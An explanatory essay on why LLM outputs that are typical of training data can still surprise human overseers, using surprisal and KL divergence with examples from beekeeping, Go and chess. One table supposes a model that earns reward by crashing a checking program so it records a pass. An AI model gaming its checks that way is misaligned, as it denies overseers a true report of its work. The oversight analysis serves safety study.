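# Novelty relative to training data and unpredictability to human overseers

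## What are the two things being compared?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write text from a very large body of text, most of it by people. Its outputs can be new in two ways. An output can be novel relative to the training data, meaning that nothing much like it occurs in the text the model learned from. It can also be unpredictable to the model's human overseers, meaning that the people who supervise the model did not expect it, which depends on what those people know.

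It is easy to infer how unpredictable a model is to human overseers from how novel its output is relative to its training data. A model trained on human writing tends to produce what is usual in human writing, so it seems to follow that its output will rarely surprise its overseers. This inference persists partly because people seldom spell it out, and doing so takes some background on how these models work.

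### How a model learns to write

Developers first train the model on a body of text called the training corpus. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds stretches of it to a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that begin at arbitrary values. For each position in a stretch, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network would give the token that did come next a higher probability another time. This first stage of training consists almost entirely of repeating these steps over trillions of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes doing this on sequences of about 8,000 tokens from web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature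 and many languages. All but the smallest of its models assign probabilities to about 250,000 possible tokens at each step.

A network learns facts without being explicitly told to, because facts help it predict the next word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A network that has learned the relevant fact puts most of the probability on Tupelo. A network that has learned only grammar and a little geography has to spread the probability over many cities, so its training loss on that word is higher.

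A model with only this training is a base model. Its probabilities approximate the training distribution, which is the probabilities with which texts and continuations occur in the source of the corpus. That source differs from the web that people see. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed duplicate pages and often-repeated lines from the training data for its Llama 3 models, and reduced the share of subjects that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. About half of the final mix was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English. So about two fifths of the mix was mathematics, reasoning and code, which many educated adults cannot read easily.

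A program generates text by sampling from the model. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text so far, runs the model again to get new probabilities, and draws again. A token with a probability of 20% is drawn about one time in five. UBC's *Why AI can’t take over creative writing* traces the idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who proposed in 1948 to model language by the probability of the next word given the words before it.

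An output is typical here when the training distribution gives it a fairly high probability in its context, even if it is unfamiliar or rare in the corpus as a whole. For example, the abbreviation "k2tog" (knit two stitches together) hardly ever occurs in web text at large, but in the middle of a knitting pattern it is one of the most likely things to come next.

Most publicly used models have had further training, much of it based on reward. *K2-Horizon* describes a procedure in which the model interacts with something such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. This shifts the model away from plain imitation and towards whatever scores well.

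### Who has to do the foreseeing

An overseer is a person or team who sets a model's tasks, judges its outputs or decides whether it may act. Developers choose what the model trains on and what earns reward. Evaluators test the model, but can only write tests for behaviour they have thought of. Rule-writers in governments and company policy teams set out what a model may do, mostly in advance. Users are overseers too. For example, someone who presses "approve" to let a model run a command on a computer is deciding whether it may act.

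Human overseers know very different things. The developer may have a doctorate in machine learning but not know how payroll tax works, while the user who runs the payroll may approve a command without being able to read it. Whether an output was foreseeable therefore depends on which overseer is meant.

### The inference

Written out in steps, the reassuring thought goes like this:

1. A language model imitates text that people wrote.
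2. Its outputs are therefore typical of such text.
3. Typical outputs are foreseeable.
4. So the people who oversee the model will not be taken by surprise.

Versions of the first half are easy to find. The philosopher Armin Schulz, in *AI's growing threat to challenging ideas*, argues that language models reproduce the average output of human language-users and so lean towards the conventional. Schulz's worry is about dull thinking and has nothing to do with oversight, but it is a clear statement of the move from imitation to typicality. (A separate argument, from Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, runs from good imitation to the absence of extinction risk, which is a different conclusion from foreseeability.)

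Many people would object before the argument reaches foreseeability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text is harder than imitating the people who wrote it. The corpus includes the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about events that perhaps no human could have predicted, and training pushes the model to predict those too. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training reinforces whatever patterns of thinking work well, wherever they come from, so human text sets no fundamental limit. "Average" is also a slightly misleading description of sampling, because a draw from the training distribution can land anywhere in its spread, and a specialist prompt shifts the whole distribution toward what a specialist would write.

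Those objections are serious, and training by reward makes them more so. But even if they all fail and every output of a model is typical of its training data, it would take a separate argument to show that human overseers could foresee those outputs. The subject here is whether that follows.

The reassuring conclusion is probably true for a large share of everyday requests. A user who asks for a thank-you letter to a neighbour gets one with the expected sentences in roughly the expected order. Later training can make outputs even more uniform. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that models trained to be helpful and safe fall into narrow habits, such as preferring 7 when asked for a random number, and that base models do better at such tasks. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*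 (2026) reports a similar narrowness in stories.

Many millions of people wrote the training text, including pharmacists, locksmiths, tax lawyers and the maintainers of obscure software, whereas the overseer is one such person or a small team. Calling both groups "people" makes it sound as if overseers are being asked to foresee the behaviour of their own kind. Someone who knew roughly what all those writers know could foresee what is typical of them, but nobody knows that much.

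An overseer has to deal with a model's specific outputs, and knowing its overall performance is not enough to predict them. Anthropic's paper "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" points out that developers can forecast how well a large generative model will predict text across a broad training distribution, but its specific capabilities and outputs are hard to anticipate.

### How much of the corpus an overseer could have read

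Oh and Linzen write that a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. That ratio needs a small correction that doesn't affect the argument. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts tokens (15.6 trillion for the largest model), and a token is usually a bit shorter than a word. At the 1.3 tokens per word that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes, 15.6 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, and the ratio falls to about 120,000.

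Newer corpora are larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, or about 25 trillion words at the same rate. Such counts are accurate only to within about a fifth, because each developer splits text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for its own corpus and says that other developers' tokenizers would produce more than 15 trillion. The conversion to words is also rough for code and mathematics, where it is unclear what counts as a word.

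Overseers are adults, so adult totals make a fairer comparison than those of twelve-year-olds. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words for a person of college age. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) gives totals for two extremes at age 60: a person whose only language has been conversation, and one who has read for sixteen hours a day since birth at 300 words a minute, which is faster than most adults read. The shares below are each total divided by the size of the corpus.

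| Person | Words met so far | As a share of Llama 3's corpus | As a share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 12 | at most 100 million | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Adult of college age | 350 million | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 73,000 |
| Person of 60, conversation only | 700 million | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| Person of 60, reading sixteen hours a day since birth | 6.3 billion | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,000 |

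Even the record reader, who could not exist, would have read only about 0.05% of Llama 3's corpus. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) puts the average adult reading speed for non-fiction at 238 words a minute, based on 190 studies. At that speed, reading the whole corpus would take more than 140,000 years of sixteen-hour days.

A team covers more of the training data than an individual, but still only a small part of it. If no two of a thousand college-age adults had ever encountered the same sentence, they would together have covered 3% of Llama 3's corpus. Their actual coverage would be lower because their reading overlaps heavily, especially on widely known material. A team also has to get a question to the member who knows the answer, which is hard when nobody has realized there is something to ask.

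Some newer corpora contain a lot of text that probably nobody has read. The four *K2-Horizon* models that share a 22-trillion-token corpus were trained partly on synthetic (software-generated) text, and the project's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of it. Such a corpus is only loosely "text that people wrote." An output typical of the synthetic part could take a form that no person has read before, although its underlying material may come from human sources.

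These ratios prove less than their size suggests. People learn from seeing and doing as well as from words, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns that comparing human words with model tokens may mislead for this reason. Text is also very repetitive. Somebody who has read fifty bread recipes can predict most of the fifty-first, and does not need to read the remaining hundred thousand. If the whole corpus were like that, an overseer could read one part in 34,000 and still be ready for nearly everything.

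But much of the knowledge in the corpus can't be inferred from other knowledge. A person can't work out from reading about bread which city Elvis Presley was born in, or which two common medicines a pharmacist would never dispense together. People have to encounter such facts somewhere, and the corpus contains far more of them than anyone has time to read. The ratios show that many outputs could be ordinary to the model and unexpected to the overseer, but how often this happens has to be measured.

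The gap can also arise with ordinary knowledge. Suppose the manager of a small firm gives a bookkeeper the month's accounts, whose two sides should balance but differ by £270. The manager expects the bookkeeper to spend an afternoon checking every entry against its receipt. Instead, the bookkeeper sees that the difference divides by nine and looks for an entry with two neighbouring digits swapped, because such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of nine. Ten minutes later, the bookkeeper finds a payment of £470 that someone typed on one side as £740. The manager is astonished, although the trick is routine among bookkeepers.

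A language model given the same accounts might open with the advice to divide by nine. That advice is a tiny part of all the text on the web, but it is one of the more likely continuations of bookkeepers' writing about accounts that will not balance. The output is therefore typical for the model, but the manager, who expected a long list of receipts, is just as astonished as before.

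## How can newness to the corpus and surprise to the overseer be measured separately?

The trick that astonished the manager was routine to the bookkeeper, a difference that can be measured with surprisal, a quantity from information theory. The surprisal of an event, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a particular predictor gave it. A fair coin landing heads has a probability of one half and a surprisal of 1 bit. Each further halving of the probability adds a bit, so ten heads in a row, with a probability of about one in a thousand, has a surprisal of 10 bits.

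An event's surprisal depends on the probability assigned to it, so newness and surprise can be measured separately by using two probability distributions. An output is new relative to the corpus if its surprisal is high under the training distribution, p, and it surprises the overseer if its surprisal is high under q, the probabilities the overseer assigns to what the model might do next.

Researchers who study reading use a similar pair of measures. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) defines surprisal given the preceding text, once for a person's internal language model and once for a trained network. Nobody can observe the human surprisal directly, so researchers predicting how long people take to read each word usually substitute the network's. In a study of oversight, that substitution would set q equal to p from the start, so the study couldn't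 measure how they differ.

### Why a perfect imitator still surprises people

Suppose the owner of an orchard asks a model what to do about a beehive that has lost its queen, and will then decide whether to follow the advice. Beekeepers have three usual remedies:

- **A.** Buy a new queen.
- **B.** Move in a frame of eggs and very young larvae from another hive, from which the workers can raise a queen of their own.
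- **C.** Stack the hive on a healthy one with a sheet of newspaper in between. The bees take a few days to chew through the paper, and by then they are used to each other's smell and do not fight.

Say that experienced beekeepers recommend these in 60%, 30% and 10% of cases, and that the model imitates them perfectly. The owner, who knows little about bees, is 90% sure that the answer will be to buy a queen. (All these percentages are invented.)

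| Remedy | Probability under p | Surprisal under p (bits) | Probability under q | Surprisal under q (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: buy a queen | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| B: add eggs and larvae | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.099 | 3.34 |
| C: stack with newspaper | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| Average over the model's answers | | 1.30 | | 2.09 |

The newspaper remedy surprises a beekeeper by 3.3 bits and the owner by 10.0. Both averages weight each remedy by p, how often the model recommends it. The beekeeper's average, 1.30 bits, is the entropy of p, written H(p). It is the surprise remaining for someone who knows exactly how often each remedy comes up but not which one will come up this time.

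The owner's average has a general form. For outputs x drawn from p, it is

Σ p(x) log₂ (1/q(x)).

Since 1/q(x) equals 1/p(x) multiplied by p(x)/q(x), and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this splits into

Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)) = H(p) + D(p||q).

The second term is the KL divergence, the average extra surprisal from predicting with q when events come from p. Here it is 0.79 bits.

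The divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm of a number t is at most t − 1. If we substitute q(x)/p(x) for t and average over p, the average logarithm is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 1 − 1 = 0. D(p||q) is the negative of that average (apart from the change of base), so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only if q matches p everywhere. A perfect imitator of human text therefore surprises someone who knows p less, on average, than it surprises anyone whose expectations differ from p.

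The third step of the reassuring argument, that typical outputs are foreseeable, fails because p doesn't limit how small q can be. All three remedies are typical, since each has a probability of at least 10% in this context. But if the owner had given the newspaper remedy one chance in a million, its surprise would have been 19.9 bits, with p unchanged. Even in a niche where specialists all agree on a single standard method, so that H(p) is zero and the model's answer never varies, an outsider who gave that method one chance in a thousand gets a 10-bit surprise.

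The owner's surprisal averages 2.09 bits but varies widely between answers. In the 60% of cases where the model says to buy a queen, the owner is less surprised than the beekeeper. The owner is more surprised in the other 40%, especially by the answer that the model gives one time in ten and the owner expected one time in a thousand. The owner has no warning of this, because the owner's own probabilities imply an average surprisal of 0.48 bits, less than a quarter of the actual figure.

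Developers use the same identity when they train a model, with the network in the owner's place. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits a model's average loss exactly into the entropy of the data and the divergence of the model from the data. The best possible predictor has no divergence, so its loss equals the entropy. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) suggested estimating both terms from how loss falls as models and computing budgets grow, using images, video and mathematical problems. So a falling training loss means that the network's divergence from p is shrinking, while the owner's stays the same because the owner has learned nothing.

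If training by reward has moved a model away from p, the formula still holds with the model's own output probabilities in place of p. Typicality and the model's habits then have to be measured separately.

### Typical in which context?

The corpus is a mixture of many kinds of writing. In symbols,

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …,

where each w is the share of documents that belong to one niche, meaning a specialty whose methods are common among its members and little known outside it, and each numbered p is the distribution within that niche. Suppose one document in 10,000 is about hives without queens, that 30% of those recommend remedy B, and that no other document mentions it. A document picked at random then recommends B with a probability of 0.0001 × 0.3, or three in 100,000. That is 15.0 bits of surprisal. Once the context points to the niche, the probability is 30% and the surprisal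 is 1.7 bits. The missing 13.3 bits are the cost of picking out one niche in 10,000, and the owner's question has already done that.

Very little context is needed to make remedy B predictable. Suppose the word "hive" is a thousand times as common in the niche's documents as elsewhere. Before the word appears, the odds that a document belongs to the niche are 1 to 9,999. Afterwards they are about 1 to 10, and the surprisal of remedy B drops from 15.0 bits to 5.2. A second, independent clue of the same strength, such as "queenless", raises the odds to about 100 to 1 and lowers the surprisal to 1.75 bits, almost exactly its value inside the niche.

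The effect has the same direction in real text, though averaging over ordinary prose makes it smaller. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, point out that the lowest average surprisal any predictor can reach on the next token is a property of the data, and that it falls as the predictor uses more of the preceding text. They trained networks from scratch on short stories and on Wikipedia articles to estimate how fast it falls. By their fits, which cover fairly short contexts, each doubling of the context removes about 20% of the remaining reducible surprisal in the stories and about 17% in Wikipedia.

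A model's training data also affects how much it gains from context. In *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2018) took a network trained only on Wikipedia and let it adjust itself after each sentence of a new text. Converted into bits, its average surprisal fell from 7.3 to 6.4 per word on fairy tales, but only from 6.6 to 6.2 on documentary accounts, which are closer to its training data. The network gained about twice as much from seeing some of the less familiar genre.

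An orchard owner who sees the same question as the model can tell from the word "queenless" which niche the answer will come from, but not what people in that niche do, which the model learned in training.

Judging "typical" in context reveals an ambiguity in the reassuring argument. If "typical" meant common across the whole corpus, typical outputs would mostly be widely known and easy to foresee, but a model that answers specialist questions also produces other outputs, and it would be of little use if it didn't. If "typical" means common in context, a good imitator's outputs are mostly typical, but the overseer may never have seen them. The argument relies on the second meaning to conclude that an imitator's outputs are typical, and on the first to conclude that the overseer can foresee them.

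### Words, texts and strategies

A single output counts as several events at once, such as the word "newspaper" appearing, a particular text appearing, and the advice being to combine two hives. Each event has its own probability, so before comparing p with q, an investigator has to decide which events to use and use the same ones for both.

The probability of a strategy is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that carry it out. There are so many of these texts that each exact wording is very improbable, even when the strategy is common. For example, a 100-token answer that averages 2 bits of surprisal per token has a total surprisal of 200 bits. That exact text is almost certainly not in the corpus, but its absence doesn't make the advice new.

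Every word of an output can be probable while the strategy is unforeseen. Suppose an overseer gives a strategy one chance in a thousand. Any text that carries out the strategy must then contain at least about 10 bits of surprise for that overseer. Spread evenly over a hundred words, that is a tenth of a bit per word, so the overseer gave each word a probability of about 93%, and no single word would stand out to someone reading along. Similarly, in a long series of computer commands, each copy, rename and delete can be ordinary and only the overall result unexpected.

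The exact text of an output can also be hard to predict when the model's behavior is easy to predict. If a user asks for a random password of twelve characters drawn from 64 symbols, each character carries 6 bits of information and the whole password carries 72, but the user already knew that the model would produce a random twelve-character password.

Grouping texts into strategies can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, so an overseer whose expectations are close to p over whole texts is also close to p over strategies. But divergence adds up over the length of a text, so a small gap per word is weak evidence that an overseer will foresee a long plan. A gap of 0.05 bits per word comes to 100 bits over a 2,000-word plan, enough for ten separate thousand-to-one surprises.

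For oversight, the right level of detail is usually the one at which a difference would change the overseer's decision. The orchard owner needs to foresee whether the hive will get a new queen or be placed on top of another hive, but not how the advice will be worded.

### Putting numbers on p and q

For single words, an investigator can read an estimate of p from a base model. For strategies, the investigator can give the base model the same prompt a thousand times and count how many answers recommend each strategy. If a hundred recommend the newspaper, p is about 0.1, give or take 0.02. Both estimates are accurate only if the base model approximates p well.

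To measure q, the investigator asks the overseer, before the output appears, to write down what the model might do and how likely each possibility is. The investigator then scores the list by the surprisal of what the model did. Overseers minimize their expected surprisal by stating the probabilities they actually hold, which follows from the same inequality that keeps the divergence from being negative.

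If an investigator shows the owner a list of three remedies that includes the newspaper, the owner will no longer give it a probability of one in a thousand. The question therefore has to be open, with some probability set aside for "something else". That makes the result coarser, because "something else" covers the newspaper and everything else the owner didn't think of. Few people could also say whether they think something has one chance in a thousand or one in ten thousand, a difference of 3.3 bits of surprisal. So a measurement of q can show fairly reliably that an output was missing from an overseer's list, but it measures the output's surprisal much less reliably.

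### Four combinations

With two separate measurements, an output can fall into any of four groups. The table counts an output as typical if p gives it a probability of at least 5% in its context, and as foreseen if q does.

| | The overseer foresaw it | The overseer did not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | The model tells the orchard owner to buy a new queen. | The model tells the orchard owner to stack two hives with newspaper in between. |
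| **Atypical** | The model ends every answer with the word "marzipan", because its developers rewarded that as an experiment. The developers expect it. | A model earns reward when a checking program records a pass. It submits a line of gibberish that crashes the checker, which then records a pass. Its developers never thought of this. |

The reassuring argument does not account for the top right cell. The bottom left cell shows that the opposite inference also fails, since an output can be unlike anything in the corpus without surprising people who know how the model came to produce it. Both examples in the bottom row involve training by reward. A perfect imitator would seldom produce any particular atypical output, because atypical outputs are by definition those to which p gives a low probability.

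Changing the overseer can move an output to a different column but not to a different row. If a beekeeper were supervising the model, the newspaper advice would move to the left-hand column but remain just as typical. The 5% line is arbitrary, and some cases are close to it. The owner gave remedy B a probability of 9.9%, so it counts as foreseen here but would not if the line were at 10%.

### Two older versions of the distinction

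The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made a similar distinction in the study of creativity. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the opening pages of the second edition of *The Creative Mind*, Boden (2004) calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is P-creative because she came up with it herself, but it is not H-creative because Shakespeare had it first.

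H-creativity is roughly newness to the corpus, if the corpus stands in for the record of human thought. P-creativity matches surprise to the overseer less closely, because it concerns the person who has the idea, and the overseer is looking at an idea that came from elsewhere. For Boden, every H-creative idea is also P-creative, since an idea new to all of history is new to its originator. But an idea can be new to the corpus without surprising the overseer, as the developers who expect "marzipan" show.

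Boden also distinguishes three kinds of surprise. The first is statistical, as when a 100-to-1 outsider wins the Derby, an event that carries about 6.7 bits of surprise for anyone who believed the odds. The second comes from an idea that fits a familiar style of thinking, though the person had never noticed that it did. Boden compares this to a driver who leaves the motorway and finds a village that was on the map all along. The third and deepest comes from an idea that had seemed impossible. Boden's *Précis of The creative mind* (1994) draws a related distinction between "improbabilist" creativity, which combines familiar ideas in unlikely ways, and "impossibilist" creativity, which produces ideas that a given way of thinking could not have generated before.

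An overseer who considers an output impossible, not just improbable, assigns it a q of zero instead of a small q. This makes the output's surprisal infinite, and the overseer's average surprisal too, however rarely the output occurs. In practice, an output the overseer never thought of usually falls under "something else" and has a small probability that the overseer never worked out.

Robotics has a still closer definition, because it includes an observer. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated predictability from legibility, which engineers had tended to treat as one property. The longer journal version, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, defines predictable motion as what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible motion as motion that lets an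 observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. A robot hand that reaches straight for a green object beside a red one is predictable to someone who knows the target, but for much of the way it could be heading for either object. If it swings wide of the red object, the target is clear sooner, but the path is less like the one the observer expected.

That definition of predictability depends on a cost C that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path, and not on how common a motion is among robots. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the probability the observer assigns to a path falls exponentially as its cost rises. Since surprisal is minus the logarithm of probability, a path's cost is its surprisal to that observer, up to a change of units and a constant. The definition is also conditional on the goal, which suits the oversight of language models, where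 the overseer has often set the task and is wondering how the model will do it.

Dragan and Srinivasa say that a key challenge is finding the cost function each observer has in mind. Early methods for legible motion assumed an observer who could see everything the robot did. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa dropped that assumption in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, because a real person watches from one particular place. Roboticists have a reasonable first guess about what observers expect, since most onlookers expect an arm to take a fairly direct path. Advice about bees has no equivalent first guess, because the orchard owner and the beekeeper would start with quite different expectations.

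## Must an overseer foresee a plan, or only understand it when shown?

The orchard owner did not foresee the advice to stack two hives with newspaper between them. That may not matter much, because the owner reads the advice before touching a hive.

An overseer foresees the advice if it is among the answers they expect before the model responds. They recognise it if, on reading it, they understand what it would do to the two colonies. They verify it if they establish that it works or is safe, perhaps by asking a beekeeper. A high surprisal under q means only that the overseer did not foresee the advice.

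People can have any one of these abilities without the others. The manager of the small firm did not foresee that the bookkeeper would divide by nine, but could have understood the reason after a minute's explanation, and could have verified the result without any explanation by comparing one receipt with the books. A patient may foresee that the doctor will prescribe an antibiotic without knowing whether it is the right one.

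### The air conditioner in the 11th century

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2015 in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanations about mathematics and AI. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if the people facing it cannot think of all the strategies it might use. It is strongly uncontainable if it also knows facts they don't and can use those facts to build strategies they would not recognise as successful even if they saw them.

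For example, running river water over surfaces indoors would make sense to a person in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house. A sketch of an air conditioner would not, unless somebody ran the machine or explained it. A pump squeezes a fluid, which makes it hot, and the fluid gives off that heat outdoors. The fluid then expands, becomes colder than the room and takes up heat indoors. This explanation is short, but it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that people in the 11th century did not know.

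Yudkowsky worried about what a far more knowledgeable agent might do to people today. The example also shows that someone can be unable to understand a strategy that is neither new nor clever. Air conditioners are commonplace in 21st-century text, and a model trained on that text would readily suggest one to someone with a hot bedroom. So p is high, the 11th-century reader's q is close to zero, and reading the answer would not help that reader understand why it works. A model that only imitated ordinary modern writing would therefore be strongly uncontainable for that reader.

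Modern overseers are better off than that reader because they can often find the facts they lack with a search or a phone call. When a model draws on a specialty its overseer doesn't know, the overseer can therefore usually get the background needed to recognise the strategy, provided they notice the need and have the time.

Whether advanced AI would be strongly uncontainable in general is a harder question. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes Yudkowsky's account of the arguments on both sides. One argument in favour is that some domains are rich and only partly understood. Human psychology is an example, and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. Another argument is historical. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, even though humans had not become a different species in between,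 and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws of nature.

However, people know some domains very well, and can be confident, for example, that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that people see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe, is also weak evidence that even the most powerful agents have limits. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, the absence of visible civilisations would be even harder to explain.

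The historical argument applies most directly to models trained on text, because people in those two centuries differed in accumulated knowledge rather than in the quality of their brains. The counterarguments are reasonable, but they concern limits on what an agent can achieve and are little help in predicting how it will do what remains possible. For example, someone who knows that lead won't turn into gold still can't predict how a refiner will extract gold from ore.

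Arbital points out that an agent less competent than people can still be unpredictable to them if it searches a part of a rich domain that people have trouble searching, and that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Conversely, a more capable agent may not surprise people in a very small domain. A perfect player of noughts and crosses, for example, can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, as long as its actions are confined to the board.

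### Predicting the win but not the moves

Greater ability brings a kind of unpredictability called Vingean, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its exact moves. They did know that it would try to win, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as such a program becomes stronger, people can be more confident of the result but less able to predict the next move.

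A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* shows that a forecast of the next move can leave out much of what a spectator knows. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the spectator gives each a probability of 5%, so any move carries 4.3 bits of surprisal. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the spectator's own probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that the spectator thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably a good move that the spectator missed if Deep Blue makes it.

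Yampolskiy turns the reasoning about Deep Blue into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. This rules out predicting every decision, but not predicting most of them. A club player might foresee nine in ten of a grandmaster's moves, many of them obvious recaptures, and still lose because of the tenth. A reader's comment under *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could in theory work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, but the work would take far too long to help an overseer.

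A forecast of the outcome reassures an overseer only if it covers everything the overseer cares about. Predicting the result is enough in chess, because nothing else counts. The orchard owner may be confident that good advice will give the bees a queen, which all three remedies aim to do, but the newspaper remedy would also leave the owner with one hive instead of two.

### How unlikely was move 37?

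In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game became famous. It was a shoulder hit, a familiar move that presses on an opposing stone from diagonally above, but AlphaGo played it further from the edge than people normally do. One participant in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* says that Michael Redmond, the expert commentator, put the stone on the display board and then moved it, apparently thinking it was an input error. Lee thought for nearly 15 minutes before replying.

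Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits of surprisal. Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations, so it is a program's estimate of what people would do. Counting how often people had played the move would hardly be possible, since a position 36 moves into a game of Go has usually never occurred before. The estimated probability is certainly low. About 325 points were still empty, so someone placing a stone at random would have chosen that one about thirty times as often as the estimate gives for a human player. But there is no good way to tell whether the true chance was 1 in 10,000 or, say, 1 in 3,000.

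Humans do sometimes play moves with odds of 1 in 10,000. Google gives Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, the same odds as move 37. Even if 300 of the empty points each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance, a player would choose one of them on about 3% of turns. Most such moves would be mistakes, and move 37 was remarkable because it was good.

The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, said in the same discussion that the move was not as good as its reputation. Other moves were about equally good, Lee's reply was fine, and the assessment of the position hardly changed. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, which is only 2 bits of surprisal. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so this does not correct the estimate of how likely a human would be to play the move. It shows that a move can be very unusual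 among people and quite normal among strong programs.

People came to understand move 37 after the match, mostly through practice. Three professionals, Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, analysed every game for commentaries that DeepMind published six months later (American Go E-Journal, 2016). By April 2017, Zhou was saying that everyone was now trying styles that nobody had tried before (Google DeepMind, 2017). KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can usefully explain the move in words, because it depends on a feel for how the position will develop over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals who have that feel today probably got it from playing and studying with programs.

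### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether top chess players could deliberately learn ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that had learned chess without any human games. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger along the chosen lines. They treated each pattern as a concept.

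They then kept only the concepts that were teachable, meaning that an earlier version of AlphaZero which lacked the concept could learn it from examples, and that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, which left fewer than 2 in 100.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but without names or descriptions of the ideas. Finally, each tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

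| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters, who were world champions, had to name AlphaZero's move before seeing it, so this was a test of foresight. On puzzles chosen to be unlike human play, they named the right move about a quarter of the time before studying and about half the time afterwards. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

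Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the sample was so small. They also note that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Some of the concepts that the filters discarded were already familiar or applied to only one position, but others may have been too hard to teach, so it is unknown how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

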